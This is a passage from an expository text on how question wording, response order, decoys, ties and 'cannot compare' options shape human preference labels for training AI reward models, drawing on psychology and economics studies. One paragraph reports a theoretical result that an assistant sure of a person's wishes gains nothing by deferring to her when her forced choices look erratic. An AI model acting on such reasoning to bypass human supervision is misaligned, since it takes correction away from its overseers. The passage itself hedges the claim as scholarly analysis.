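A company that chooses side-by-side comparisons still has to word the question, order the two responses, and decide whether to show any others beside them. These decisions would hardly matter if annotators reported fixed preferences.

### Equivalent descriptions, different choices

Slovic uses the term "description invariance" for the assumption that a preference between two options should not depend on how they are described. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known evidence against it in 1981. They asked students to imagine an outbreak likely to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155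 students read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

The effect is real, though probably smaller than it first appeared. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in dozens of samples in 2014 and found an effect about half the original size. Psychologists still argue about what it means. David Mandel pointed out that "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", which would make the certain option better in one version than in the other. He reported in 2014 that the effect vanished when the text said "exactly 200". Chick, Reyna and Corbin removed the ambiguity in other ways and still found an effect.

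If a company changes its instructions from "Which response is more useful?" to "Which response is less likely to mislead?", an annotator could start looking for omissions, such as the missing health insurance in the direct response about leaving a job. If her answer changes, the new wording may have swayed her, or she may have correctly understood a different request.

Annotators' beliefs about what the labels are for can also affect their responses. Treiman, Ho and Kool reported in 2024 that people rejected more unfair offers in a bargaining game when they thought their decisions would train an AI, even though each rejection cost them money. The participants seem to have been teaching the AI how to behave as well as making their own choices.

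### Changing the question in a delivery game

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to use this sensitivity to change how people answered, so that the labels would better match a given formula for how people form preferences. Researchers usually look for a formula that matches people instead.

The subjects learned a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. An ordinary move loses one point, a move onto brick loses two, and a coin adds one point whenever the vehicle lands on it. After learning these values, the subjects compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

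There are at least two sensible ways to judge a path. Partial return is the number of points the vehicle earns along it. If G is that total, the partial return model puts the chance that someone prefers path 1 to path 2 at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the points earned as the score. Regret is the number of points that the vehicle's decisions threw away compared with perfect play. Write V\*(s) for the most points it can still earn from position s, and Q\*(s, a) for the most it can still earn if it makes move a there. The regret of a path is the sum of the losses at each move,

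$$R = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

and the regret model favours the path with less of it:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_2 - R_1)}}$$

When moves have predictable results, regret is the best possible score from the start, minus the points earned so far, minus the best score still available at the end.

Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination. Perfect play earns 45 points, because the first five moves lose one point each and the sixth earns 50 on arrival. Path 1 goes directly away from the destination over three coins, which offset the points lost by moving, so its partial return is 0. The vehicle can still earn 44 by turning round, so the regret is 45 − 0 − 44 = 1. Path 2 makes three ordinary moves towards the destination. Its partial return is −3, but the vehicle can still earn 48, so its regret is 45 + 3 − 48 = 0. The partial return model gives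 path 1 a 95% chance of being preferred over path 2, while the regret model gives it 27%. A company that fits the wrong model to people's labels could therefore learn the wrong values from sensible answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards one model or the other:

- They displayed each path's partial return or regret during the comparison, without telling people to use it. No company could normally do this, since it would need to know the values it was trying to learn.
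- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback.
- They changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

To measure the effect, they applied each formula to the true points and calculated the same penalty used to train a reward model. A lower average penalty than the control group's means people's answers followed the formula more closely.

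| Intervention | People per group (intervention / control) | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show the quantity | 39 or 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

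The new game had a spaceship and different point values. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue. The control group's answers were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it earned along the way. The answers did not move significantly towards a model based on those two factors, but they did move significantly towards the regret model, which the wording was not meant to encourage. Designers evidently can't assume that a question will have the intended effect.

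The evidence for changing the question is thin. Each group had nine people who judged 50 pairs each, and the tests compared individual labels, so the 450 labels per group carry less information than 450 independent labels would. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited for this experiment because they failed a comprehension test or preferred driving into a sheep. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may no longer be comparable. The trained groups also saw different questions, so training alone may not explain their results.

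### Better measurement or a manufactured answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change only how people turn their underlying values into answers, not the values themselves. This is reasonable in the delivery game, where everyone has learned that a sheep loses them 50 points and no wording of the question changes that. People asked "Which path do you prefer?" have to guess whether to judge the results or the decisions, and a more exact question removes the guesswork. The researchers compare this to a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. A company might want to ask about both the result and the decision.

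The objection is that closer agreement with a formula does not show that the labels measure anything better. Suppose a company printed a score beside each response, and its annotators always chose the response with the higher score. The formula would fit almost perfectly, but the labels would contain only what the company already believed. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that the field is refining how it processes human feedback without checking that the feedback contains genuine preferences. An intervention that makes labels easier to process could make that problem worse.

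The researchers could test this objection in the delivery game because they knew the true points. They inferred a reward from each set of labels, worked out the best way to play under that reward, and checked how well it scored in the real game. Labels from people trained on regret led to near-perfect play more often than the control labels did. Labels collected with either change to the question did so too, although the researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test. Training people on partial return made their answers fit the formula much better but still led to comparatively poor play.

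The researchers blame this on a known weakness of the partial return model. If both paths have three moves, adding 10 points to every move adds 30 to each total and leaves the difference unchanged, so nobody can tell from the labels whether an ordinary move loses one point or earns nine. If it earned nine, the vehicle would score highest by never reaching its destination. The two possibilities can be told apart only from pairs in which one path ends early, which made up 72 of the 500 pairs.

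With AI text, there is usually no known score to check against. The annotator comparing the direct response A with the thorough response B may already give directness a weight of 0.6, in which case a clearer question helps her report it. If she has no settled weight, asking "Which response would help the user decide tonight?" may lead her to 0.6, while asking "Which response shows better judgement?" may lead her to 0.4. The company's choice of question would then have helped produce the weight. Either question could produce consistent labels that fit the model well, so consistency would not justify choosing one over the other.

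That can still be legitimate when the company wants annotators to apply its standard, but not when it wants to learn what people already preferred. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF does both. It resembles a survey because companies collect and combine people's judgements, and it resembles content moderation because the results determine what a system may write. Companies tell annotators in advance what good behaviour means, then filter out or merge their disagreements. Booth also worked on the delivery game experiments, so the two papers do not represent opposing sides.

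D'Alonzo and colleagues find that RLHF falls short of established survey standards on several points, including construct validity (whether a question measures what it claims to measure), how companies define the population they want to hear from, and how they combine and interpret the answers. The researchers base much of this on OpenAI's public documents since 2017, and the company's internal practice could be better or worse than what it discloses. But an outsider who can't see the question can't tell whether an annotator was reporting a preference or following a rule.

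### Testing the layout as a survey designer would

Survey designers often give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, did this with labels for training a classifier. They asked 917 people in the United States to judge 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, changing only the arrangement of the questions and keeping the definitions the same.

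| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All hate speech questions, then all offensive language questions | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All offensive language questions, then all hate speech questions | 59.0% | 31.8% |

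The single screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. People answering surveys often settle for a good-enough answer to save effort, and someone who has ticked one box may not look hard for a reason to tick another. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. When the questions came in two batches, people applied each label less often if it was in the second batch.

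The layout also had a modest effect on the classifiers trained on these labels. When the researchers tested them on labels from all five layouts, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Classifiers did not do better when the test labels came from the same layout as their training labels, so they had not simply learned patterns specific to one layout.

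Kern and colleagues suggest that such differences are error if each tweet has a correct label, but that if the answers under different layouts are equally valid, the researcher who chooses a layout is choosing what the model will learn. They also note that in surveys, wording and order affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts. Opinions about AI responses may therefore be at least as sensitive as hate speech labels, but this needs to be tested on comparison labels.

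### Which response comes first

The simplest layout decision in a comparison is which response comes first. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found a slight imbalance toward the second response in a dataset from the chip company Nvidia. Several annotators read each pair, rated each response, and then said which was better and by how much. Their average preference was for Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks, for Response 1 in 36.5%, and a tie in the rest.

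This may be an order effect, since people may remember the later response more vividly. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Response 2 was also rated more helpful more often, by 39.3% to 33.9%, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because annotators gave those ratings after seeing the responses in the same order.

Either way, the imbalance is small. Response 2 won about 53% of the tasks that had a winner, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of about 0.13. Most of the imbalance came from "slightly better" ratings, which favoured Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%. If order is responsible, it mainly affects close calls, such as the choice between a direct response and a thorough one.

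A better test shows people the same responses in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged 15 pairs of AI responses and the same 15 pairs reversed. The researchers counted how many pairs each person judged in a biased way. Such a test should record which position people favour, because someone who clicks at random will pick the same position both times in about half of the pairs. If she picks the left response both times in four pairs and the right response both times in another four, she is inconsistent but shows no preference for a side. If the counts are seven and one, she probably favours the left.

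Most companies can reduce the problem by showing the responses in random order. This stops order from helping one response more than another, but it doesn't recover the labels that annotators would have given without the bias. Suppose A is truly 0.6 points ahead of B, and appearing second adds one point to a response's score, far more than the Nvidia data suggest. A wins 83% of comparisons when it comes second and 40% when it comes first. With random order it wins about 62%, compared with 65% if position had no effect. The reward model would still score A above B but would underestimate the gap.

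Earlier items can also influence a judgement. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for links between successive labels in three datasets and found that people were sometimes more likely to repeat the label they had just given, and sometimes less likely. A poor item could pull the next rating down, or make the next item look better by contrast. If every annotator judges the same bad response just before another response, it may raise or lower every label the second one receives. Giving each annotator a different random order prevents this.

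### Adding a third response

So far the annotator has seen only A and B. A scores 8 for directness and 4 for thoroughness, while B scores 5 and 7. Now suppose the company adds response C, a weaker version of A that scores 7 and 3. C is worse than A on both qualities, but it is still more direct than B. Nobody who cares about these two qualities should choose C, so it should not affect the choice between the others. If w is the weight on directness, A's lead over B is

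$$(8 - 5)w + (4 - 7)(1 - w) = 6w - 3$$

and C does not appear in it. Whatever the annotator's weight is, A's lead stays the same unless C changes the weight itself.

In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that adding an inferior option can change how people choose between the existing ones. To choices between products such as cars, restaurants and beers, they added a decoy that was clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other. People tended to choose the option that beat the decoy more often than before. In a 1992 example from Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people could take either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When the experimenters added a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share taking the elegant pen rose to 46%.

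The compromise effect is people's tendency to favour a middle option. Suppose the company adds D, an exhaustive response that scores 2 for directness and 10 for thoroughness. No response is now worse than another on both qualities, and all three average 6 if the annotator weights the qualities equally, but B has become the middle option. In Simonson and Tversky's experiment, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When an expensive camera was also available, 57% chose the mid-priced camera, 22% the cheap one and 21% the expensive one. If the company had instead added a very blunt response scoring 10 for directness and 2 for thoroughness, A would have been in the middle.

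Both effects violate independence from the other options shown. The camera and pen results also violate a weaker condition called regularity, which requires only that adding an option never increases the share of people choosing an existing one. Regularity helps separate context dependence from disagreement between people. If everyone has a fixed ranking, a new option can take supporters mostly from one existing option, such as the cheap camera, but it cannot give the mid-priced camera new supporters. A clear rise in the mid-priced camera's share therefore means that the new option has changed some people's preferences between the original two.

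Simonson proposed in 1989 that people choose the option they can find the best reasons for. Beating C on everything is a reason to choose A, and avoiding both extremes is a reason to choose B when D is present. In his experiments, both effects tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choices to others. Asking annotators to explain their rankings might therefore make their labels depend more on the other responses shown.

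### When a ranking becomes a set of pairs

Companies sometimes ask annotators to rank several responses at once, because one ranking yields many comparison labels. For its InstructGPT models of 2022, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine responses to a request. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The standard extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to several options gives the chance of choosing A from a set S as

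$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}$$

The chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B equals e raised to the power of A's score minus B's, whatever else is in the set. Under this formula, splitting a ranking into pairs doesn't distort the comparison between A and B.

If the other responses affect how annotators rank A and B, splitting the ranking into pairs hides this effect by discarding the record of what else was shown. Suppose annotators divide evenly when they see A and B alone, but 58% rank A above B when C is also present. The pairs taken from these rankings imply a score gap of about 0.32 in A's favour. If the third response had been a weaker version of B, the gap might have been 0.32 in B's favour. In both cases, the labels used to train the reward model record only which response in each pair people preferred.

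These errors might not cancel out. The responses in a ranking usually come from a small number of chatbots, often just one. If a chatbot tends to write direct answers, many rankings will contain one good direct answer and several slightly worse ones, each of which could act as a decoy for the best. The reward model would then overvalue directness, and training on it would lead the chatbot to write even more direct answers. This is a prediction from the decoy effect and would need testing on actual rankings.

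Methods for choosing what to show could add to the problem. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) develops ways to select lists of items so that people's ratings or rankings provide as much information as possible. But if how people rank two items depends on what else is in the list, a company that selects lists this way is also selecting what influences its annotators. It should show important pairs in more than one list and record the full list with each label.

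### Whether the effects reach annotators

The decoy effect is less dependable than the early experiments suggested. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued in 2014 that it mostly appears when experimenters describe every attribute with a number, such as a durability rating of 7.2 for a toaster oven. They generally did not find it when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also reported difficulty finding the effect with pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions.

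Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy can work only if people notice that it is worse than one of the options and do not already have a strong preference between the other two. Simonson made a similar criticism of the failed replications. This is a fair point about the psychology, but it also supports much of what Frederick and colleagues said about practical importance, because many real choices do not meet those conditions.

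Whether options are described with numbers does not fully explain when the decoy effect occurs. Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues found the effect in 2013 when people judged the size of rectangles, without any numbers. Mikhail Spektor and colleagues reported in 2018 that rearranging such shapes could reverse the effect, so that the decoy made people less likely to choose the option it resembled. Researchers have doubted the compromise effect less, and Müller, Kroll and Vogt found in 2012 that it persisted when people had to pay for what they chose.

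These experiments used products and shapes, so they can't show how strongly either effect influences human judgements of AI text. In a somewhat more relevant study of search engines, Nuo Chen, Jiqun Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that decoy results affected which documents people clicked and how useful they found them. But the study used logs of past searches, so other differences between the result pages may explain some of the pattern.

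AI responses don't come with scores for directness or thoroughness, which by Frederick and colleagues' argument should weaken the decoy effect. An annotator may not notice that the decoy, C, is worse than A on both qualities if the two are written differently. She is much more likely to notice if C is A with a useful paragraph missing, and several attempts by one chatbot at the same request can be that similar. The compromise effect may be easier to trigger, since annotators can easily see which of three responses is the medium-length one.

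A company could test this by randomly assigning annotators to rank either A and B alone or A and B with C, then comparing how often each group placed A above B. It would need roughly 600 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 58%. C should contain nothing useful that is missing from A and B. If C mentions health insurance and A does not, an annotator may rank A lower because she learned from C what A left out.

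## Giving annotators a way to report no preference

An annotator who reads two responses and finds neither better usually has to choose one anyway. Some interfaces let her report a tie, but few let her say that she can't compare the two, which is different from judging them equally good.

### Telling a tie from a missing preference

Write A ≽ B when the annotator judges A at least as good as B. There are four possibilities for any pair:

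- A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, so she prefers A.
- B ≽ A holds and A ≽ B does not, so she prefers B.
- Both hold, so she is indifferent.
- Neither holds, so A and B are incomparable for her.

Completeness rules out incomparability, and a single incomparable pair is enough to make her preferences incomplete.

Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell incomparability from indifference. Suppose an annotator can't choose between responses A and B, and someone adds a sentence to A that she considers an improvement, making A+. Since she prefers A+ to A, transitivity requires her to prefer A+ to B if she is indifferent between A and B. If she still can't choose between A+ and B, she was not indifferent between A and B.

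In the running example, the undecided annotator accepts any weight on directness between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose she prefers one response to another only if it wins at every weight in that range. Now raise A's thoroughness from 4 to 4.5, leaving its directness at 8 and B's scores at 5 and 7:

| Weight on directness | A | A+ | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.25 | 6.0 |
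| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

A+ beats A at every weight. It beats B at 0.6 but loses to B at 0.4, so the annotator still has no preference between A+ and B. Someone with a firm weight of 0.5 would have called A and B a tie, and the extra half point would have made them prefer A+ to B. For the undecided annotator, A wins at every weight only if its thoroughness rises above 5, and B wins at every weight only if A's thoroughness falls below 2.5.

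The test can go wrong if annotators don't notice small differences. An annotator might see that A+ is better than A but fail to notice that B is slightly better than A and A+ slightly better than B. She would then seem to have no preference when she has only missed these differences. A convincing experiment has to rule this out.

### Why someone might have no preference

The annotator's difficulty in the example is a conflict between values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a more serious case, a person choosing between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country where she would have material security but no political freedom. She may understand both lives well and still be unable to say which is better.

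Lack of information can have the same effect. An annotator can't tell whether blunt advice to resign is good without knowing how much the user has saved. The company can help here by adding that amount to the request, but more facts might not settle a conflict between values.

People may also never have thought about the options. Someone who has never run a business may have no view on which of two marketing plans is better, and may not know what to look for.

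Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, propose a definition that makes incompleteness easier to test. On their definition, a person prefers one option to another, or is indifferent, only if her intuitive attraction stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. They argue that random variation alone would not refute completeness, since a complete ranking plus noise could produce it. But preference reversals and framing effects are systematic, so they count as evidence that people lack a preference between some options.

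This definition may count too many preferences as incomplete. If a question pushes everyone's answers slightly towards A, it may distort the answers of some people who do have a preference. Experiments that let people decline to choose give more direct evidence of incompleteness.

### Whether a rational person must have an answer

The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to do utility theory without completeness. He thought that completeness, like other assumptions in the theory, described people inaccurately, but he also found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Some choices involve situations a person will never face, and others are too complex for her to have an honest intuition. She might prefer cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea that probably yields coffee, prefer the gamble to cocoa when it probably yields tea, and refuse to name the odds at which she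 would switch. Aumann saw no reason why she must name them to be rational.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz called such options incommensurable, and treated failure of the small-improvement test as the mark of incommensurability. In one of his examples, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly better legal career still would not be better than the musical one. Raz held that either choice is reasonable and neither is required, so a person who simply picks one has made no mistake.

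Ruth Chang argued in 2002 that many of these options are comparable. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented painter with no ability. She imagines a chain of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. She finds it implausible that one small step could make a painter incomparable with Mozart, so she infers that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Yet neither seems better, and they fail the small-improvement test for equality. She concludes that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A common reply is that her argument resembles the old puzzle about a heap, where assuming that removing one grain never makes a difference leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

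Other philosophers deny that there is a gap or a fourth relation. John Broome argued in 1997 that "better than" may be vague in these cases, as "bald" is vague for a man with thinning hair. Donald Regan argued the same year that in every case either one option is better or the two are equal, but that we often don't know which.

These arguments are mostly about which option is better, and even if Regan is right about that, an annotator could lack a preference. The corresponding claim about preferences is that the annotator has a complete ranking but doesn't know it. If so, more time and practice should bring her to the same answer however the company asks. If she thinks carefully and still picks A under one fair version of the question and B under another, the claim is harder to believe.

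### Looking for missing preferences in choices

Economists have mostly tested for incomplete preferences using gambles and small prizes. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone a choice between a gamble and a sure sum to a later session, at a small cost. Someone who is indifferent should not pay to postpone, since she would be equally happy with either option now. Enough people paid that Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded preferences are "significantly incomplete". But a person might also pay because she expects her tastes to change.

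Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, tried to avoid this problem. They gave students 21 choices between two urns of red and black balls. A student won €15 if a ball of her chosen colour came out. The chance of winning with the first urn was known and fell from 100% to 0% across the choices, in steps of five percentage points. The second urn's mix was unknown and never changed. Students could also choose a middle option labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device picked the urn.

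Someone who assigns the second urn a single chance, such as 40%, should choose the middle option in at most one row, the one where the first urn has the same chance. But someone who finds every chance from 33% to 47% plausible can't rank the urns in the rows where the first urn has a 35%, 40% or 45% chance, and may choose the middle option in all three.

Of the 35 students in the main analysis, 48% chose the middle option at least twice. Cettolin and Riedl had excluded another 20 who made plainly bad choices in the first or last row, but including them gave similar results. They also tested three other explanations:

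- Students might treat nearby chances as the same. The researchers estimated each student's sensitivity from 33 other gambles, and only 3 of the 17 repeat users were insensitive enough for this to explain their choices.
- Students might make mistakes or miss small differences. When a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, 90% of a new group used the middle option at most once.
- Students might click the middle option without much thought. When a third group could win €20 from the unknown urn, about 60% used the option repeatedly, and they tended to use it at higher known chances. This is what the researchers had predicted, since a 33% to 47% chance of €20 has the same average value as a 44% to 63% chance of €15.

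Another possibility is that some people like letting a coin decide. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested this with a further experiment. About half of the participants had earlier made choices that did not fit complete preferences. Of these, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. The clearest evidence of incompleteness therefore comes from roughly a quarter of all participants.

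Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had people rank gambles and paid them according to the preferences estimated from their rankings. About 40% said at least once that they couldn't rank a pair, though not often. When people were forced to choose, their answers became less consistent and more of their preferences reversed. Counting indirect signs as well raised the share of people with some incomplete preferences to as much as 98%, but that figure depends more on how one interprets inconsistent choices.

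The two research teams disagree about why preferences are incomplete. Cettolin and Riedl found little repeated use of the middle option when the odds were known, which suggests that uncertainty about the odds caused the incompleteness. Nielsen and Rigotti found similar incompleteness with known odds and attributed it more to imprecise tastes than to imprecise beliefs. Nielsen and Rigotti's explanation is more relevant to annotators, who can read both responses in full and may still not know what to value in them.

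*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) asked subjects to choose from menus of gift cards. They could choose several items, which expressed indifference, or avoid choosing at a small expected cost, which suggested that their preferences were incomplete. Over 50 decisions, ordinary utility maximisation best described about 33% of subjects and a model of incomplete preferences about 22%. Neither model fitted the remaining subjects well. Incomplete preferences therefore seem fairly common even for simple prizes, but a company can't use these figures to estimate what share of its comparison labels lack a preference.

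### What a forced choice records

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model what someone might do when she has to choose between incomparable options. She settles on a weight for the occasion, and it varies from one occasion to the next. Let t be the average weight on directness, τ its standard deviation, and d₁ and d₂ the first response's lead in directness and thoroughness. The probability that she picks the first response is then approximately

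$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The numerator is the first response's average lead. The denominator grows when the responses are better on different qualities.

Suppose t is 0.5 and τ is 0.05, so about 95% of her weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6. She picks A over B half the time. She picks A+ over B 82% of the time and A+ over A almost every time, although A+ scores an average of 0.25 points higher than each. The 82% looks like a moderately strong preference for A+ over B, but she would have declined to choose if the interface had let her.

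Instead of varying the weight she gives each quality, an annotator might first rule out any response that is worse than another on every quality, then use some other rule to choose among the rest. If all the annotators pick the shorter response when they can't decide, the reward model will learn to reward brevity, and checking for agreement won't reveal the problem because their labels will agree almost perfectly.

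Benavoli and colleagues also show how forced choices could affect an AI assistant that decides when to defer to a person. In their model, an assistant that is certain what the person wants gains nothing by deferring to her if her choices look erratic. Forced choices make a rational person with incomplete preferences look erratic. If she can report that options are incomparable, deferring to her is again never the worse option. This is a theorem about a simplified assistant, so it doesn't establish that today's chatbots escape supervision for this reason.

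The philosopher Kangyu Wang argues more generally in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that a system trained on people's choices can't reliably learn what they value. Suppose someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. She may have preferred Lisbon from the start, found the cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it. Her choice is the same in all three cases, so the system can't distinguish between them.

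I think the argument succeeds against choices taken alone, but some cases matter more than others. If she came to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it, the label records a preference she now holds. If many people pick arbitrarily and evenly, the reward model learns roughly equal scores, and training doesn't push the chatbot strongly towards either answer. The most damaging case is when people follow the same rule, such as choosing the shorter response, because training then treats the rule as something they value.

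A nearly even split doesn't show that two options are incomparable either, since other causes can produce the same split. Wang makes a similar point about measures of a model's uncertainty, which can't distinguish a hard choice from a tie.

### What an interface can offer

Each extra answer lets someone who uses the data later separate some of these cases:

| Answer offered | What it adds | What it still leaves mixed together |
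| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B only | A winner for every pair | Real preferences, slips and arbitrary picks |
| Tie | A way to avoid naming a winner | Indifference, incomparability and differences too small to notice |
| Both bad | A judgement of quality | Whether one bad response is better than the other |
| Cannot compare | A possible missing preference | Conflict between values and lack of knowledge |
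| Skip | A way to leave the task | Incomparability, tiredness, distaste and technical faults |
| Strength scale | Strong and weak leanings | Weak preferences and arbitrary picks, near the middle |

Some of the best-known work on learning from human comparisons let people do more than pick a winner. In experiments that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, people compared short video clips of simulated robots and game-playing agents. They could also say that two clips were equally good or that the clips couldn't be compared. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs people couldn't compare.

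Later interfaces have often made it harder to report no preference. Anthropic's eight-point scale, described earlier, had no option for a tie. For Llama 2, a chatbot released in 2023, Meta made annotators pick a response and then say how much better it was, with "negligibly better / unsure" as the lowest category. That category combines a slight preference with no preference. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted about 81% of the choices marked "significantly better", but only about 55% of those in the lowest category. Many choices in the lowest category evidently contained little that the model could learn.

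Most published figures on how often people use these options are for ties. In the human comparisons that Bansal, Dang and Grover collected, the pooled verdict was "equal" for about 31% of pairs. Visitors to Arena could choose either response, a tie or "both are bad". About 31% of the 57,477 Arena votes released for a public competition in 2024 were recorded as ties. The file had no separate column for "both are bad", so its users couldn't tell whether those voters thought the responses were good or bad. The Nvidia data had about 22% ties after averaging, but averaging can produce a tie when annotators disagree.

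None of these percentages measures how often annotators were indifferent. In Cettolin and Riedl's experiments, people who apparently had no preference chose an option for reporting indifference. Annotators who have only a tie button may well do the same.

Wang doubts that adding a "cannot compare" button would work for large groups, because respondents would have to do the conceptual work of distinguishing incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference. Relying on a few trained experts instead would make the answers less representative. There is some evidence that ordinary people can use such an option sensibly. In a 2012 study that Cailloux and Destercke cite, Deparis and colleagues let people state incomparability explicitly and found that conflict between the options' attributes led them to do so.

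A company could also run the small-improvement test without explaining the philosophy to annotators. When an annotator reports a tie between responses A and B, the company shows her A and a slightly improved version, A+, to check that she notices the improvement. It then asks her to compare A+ with B, with the tie option still available. If she now chooses A+, she was probably indifferent between A and B. If she reports another tie, her preference may be incomplete, especially if she keeps reporting ties after larger improvements. The company would need to limit the test to a sample of pairs, since it requires a rewritten response and two more judgements.

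### Whether an opt-out invites low effort

An annotator paid by the task could use "cannot compare" to avoid reading two long responses. Survey researchers have argued for decades about a similar problem with "don't know" options. Some expected the option to spare people from inventing opinions, while others thought it would let people avoid the work of finding out what they believe.

Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested both ideas in 2002 with nine experiments in three household surveys. People chose "no opinion" more often when they had less education, put little effort into the survey, or were asked the question late in the interview. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time or less sensitive to a meaningful change in the question. The researchers concluded that offering a "no opinion" option may not improve the data and may lose some real opinions.

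This is good evidence that some people who opt out do have a preference. It is weaker evidence against ever giving annotators an opt-out, because a survey respondent may be avoiding a political question she has barely considered, whereas an annotator can read both responses and still be unable to decide.

Experiments with real goods were more favourable to opting out. *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, compared people who were forced to choose with people who could defer at a small cost. The choices made by the second group were generally more consistent, perhaps partly because they deferred the hard ones. Such deferral may suit the company if it wants labels that record settled preferences, but the company would lose the cases it most needs if it wants to know how the chatbot should answer hard questions.

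Dropping the opt-outs can also bias the data. The political scientist Adam Berinsky argued in 1999 that some Americans who opposed government efforts to integrate schools answered "don't know" to hide their view, so the recorded answers overstated support. An annotator might also opt out to avoid admitting that she prefers a rude but useful response.

A company can discourage annotators from opting out just to save time by asking for a brief reason, so that opting out takes about as long as choosing. It can include some pairs with an obvious winner and look for annotators who say they can't compare them. It can also randomly assign annotators to versions of the task with and without the option, and check whether the option removes mainly inconsistent labels or useful ones as well.

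The company can also keep the forced choice. After an annotator says she can't compare A and B, the company can ask which she would pick if she had to, and store the two answers separately. If she picks A, the record shows that she leaned towards A but didn't regard this as a preference.

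## Checking whether a label would survive a second elicitation

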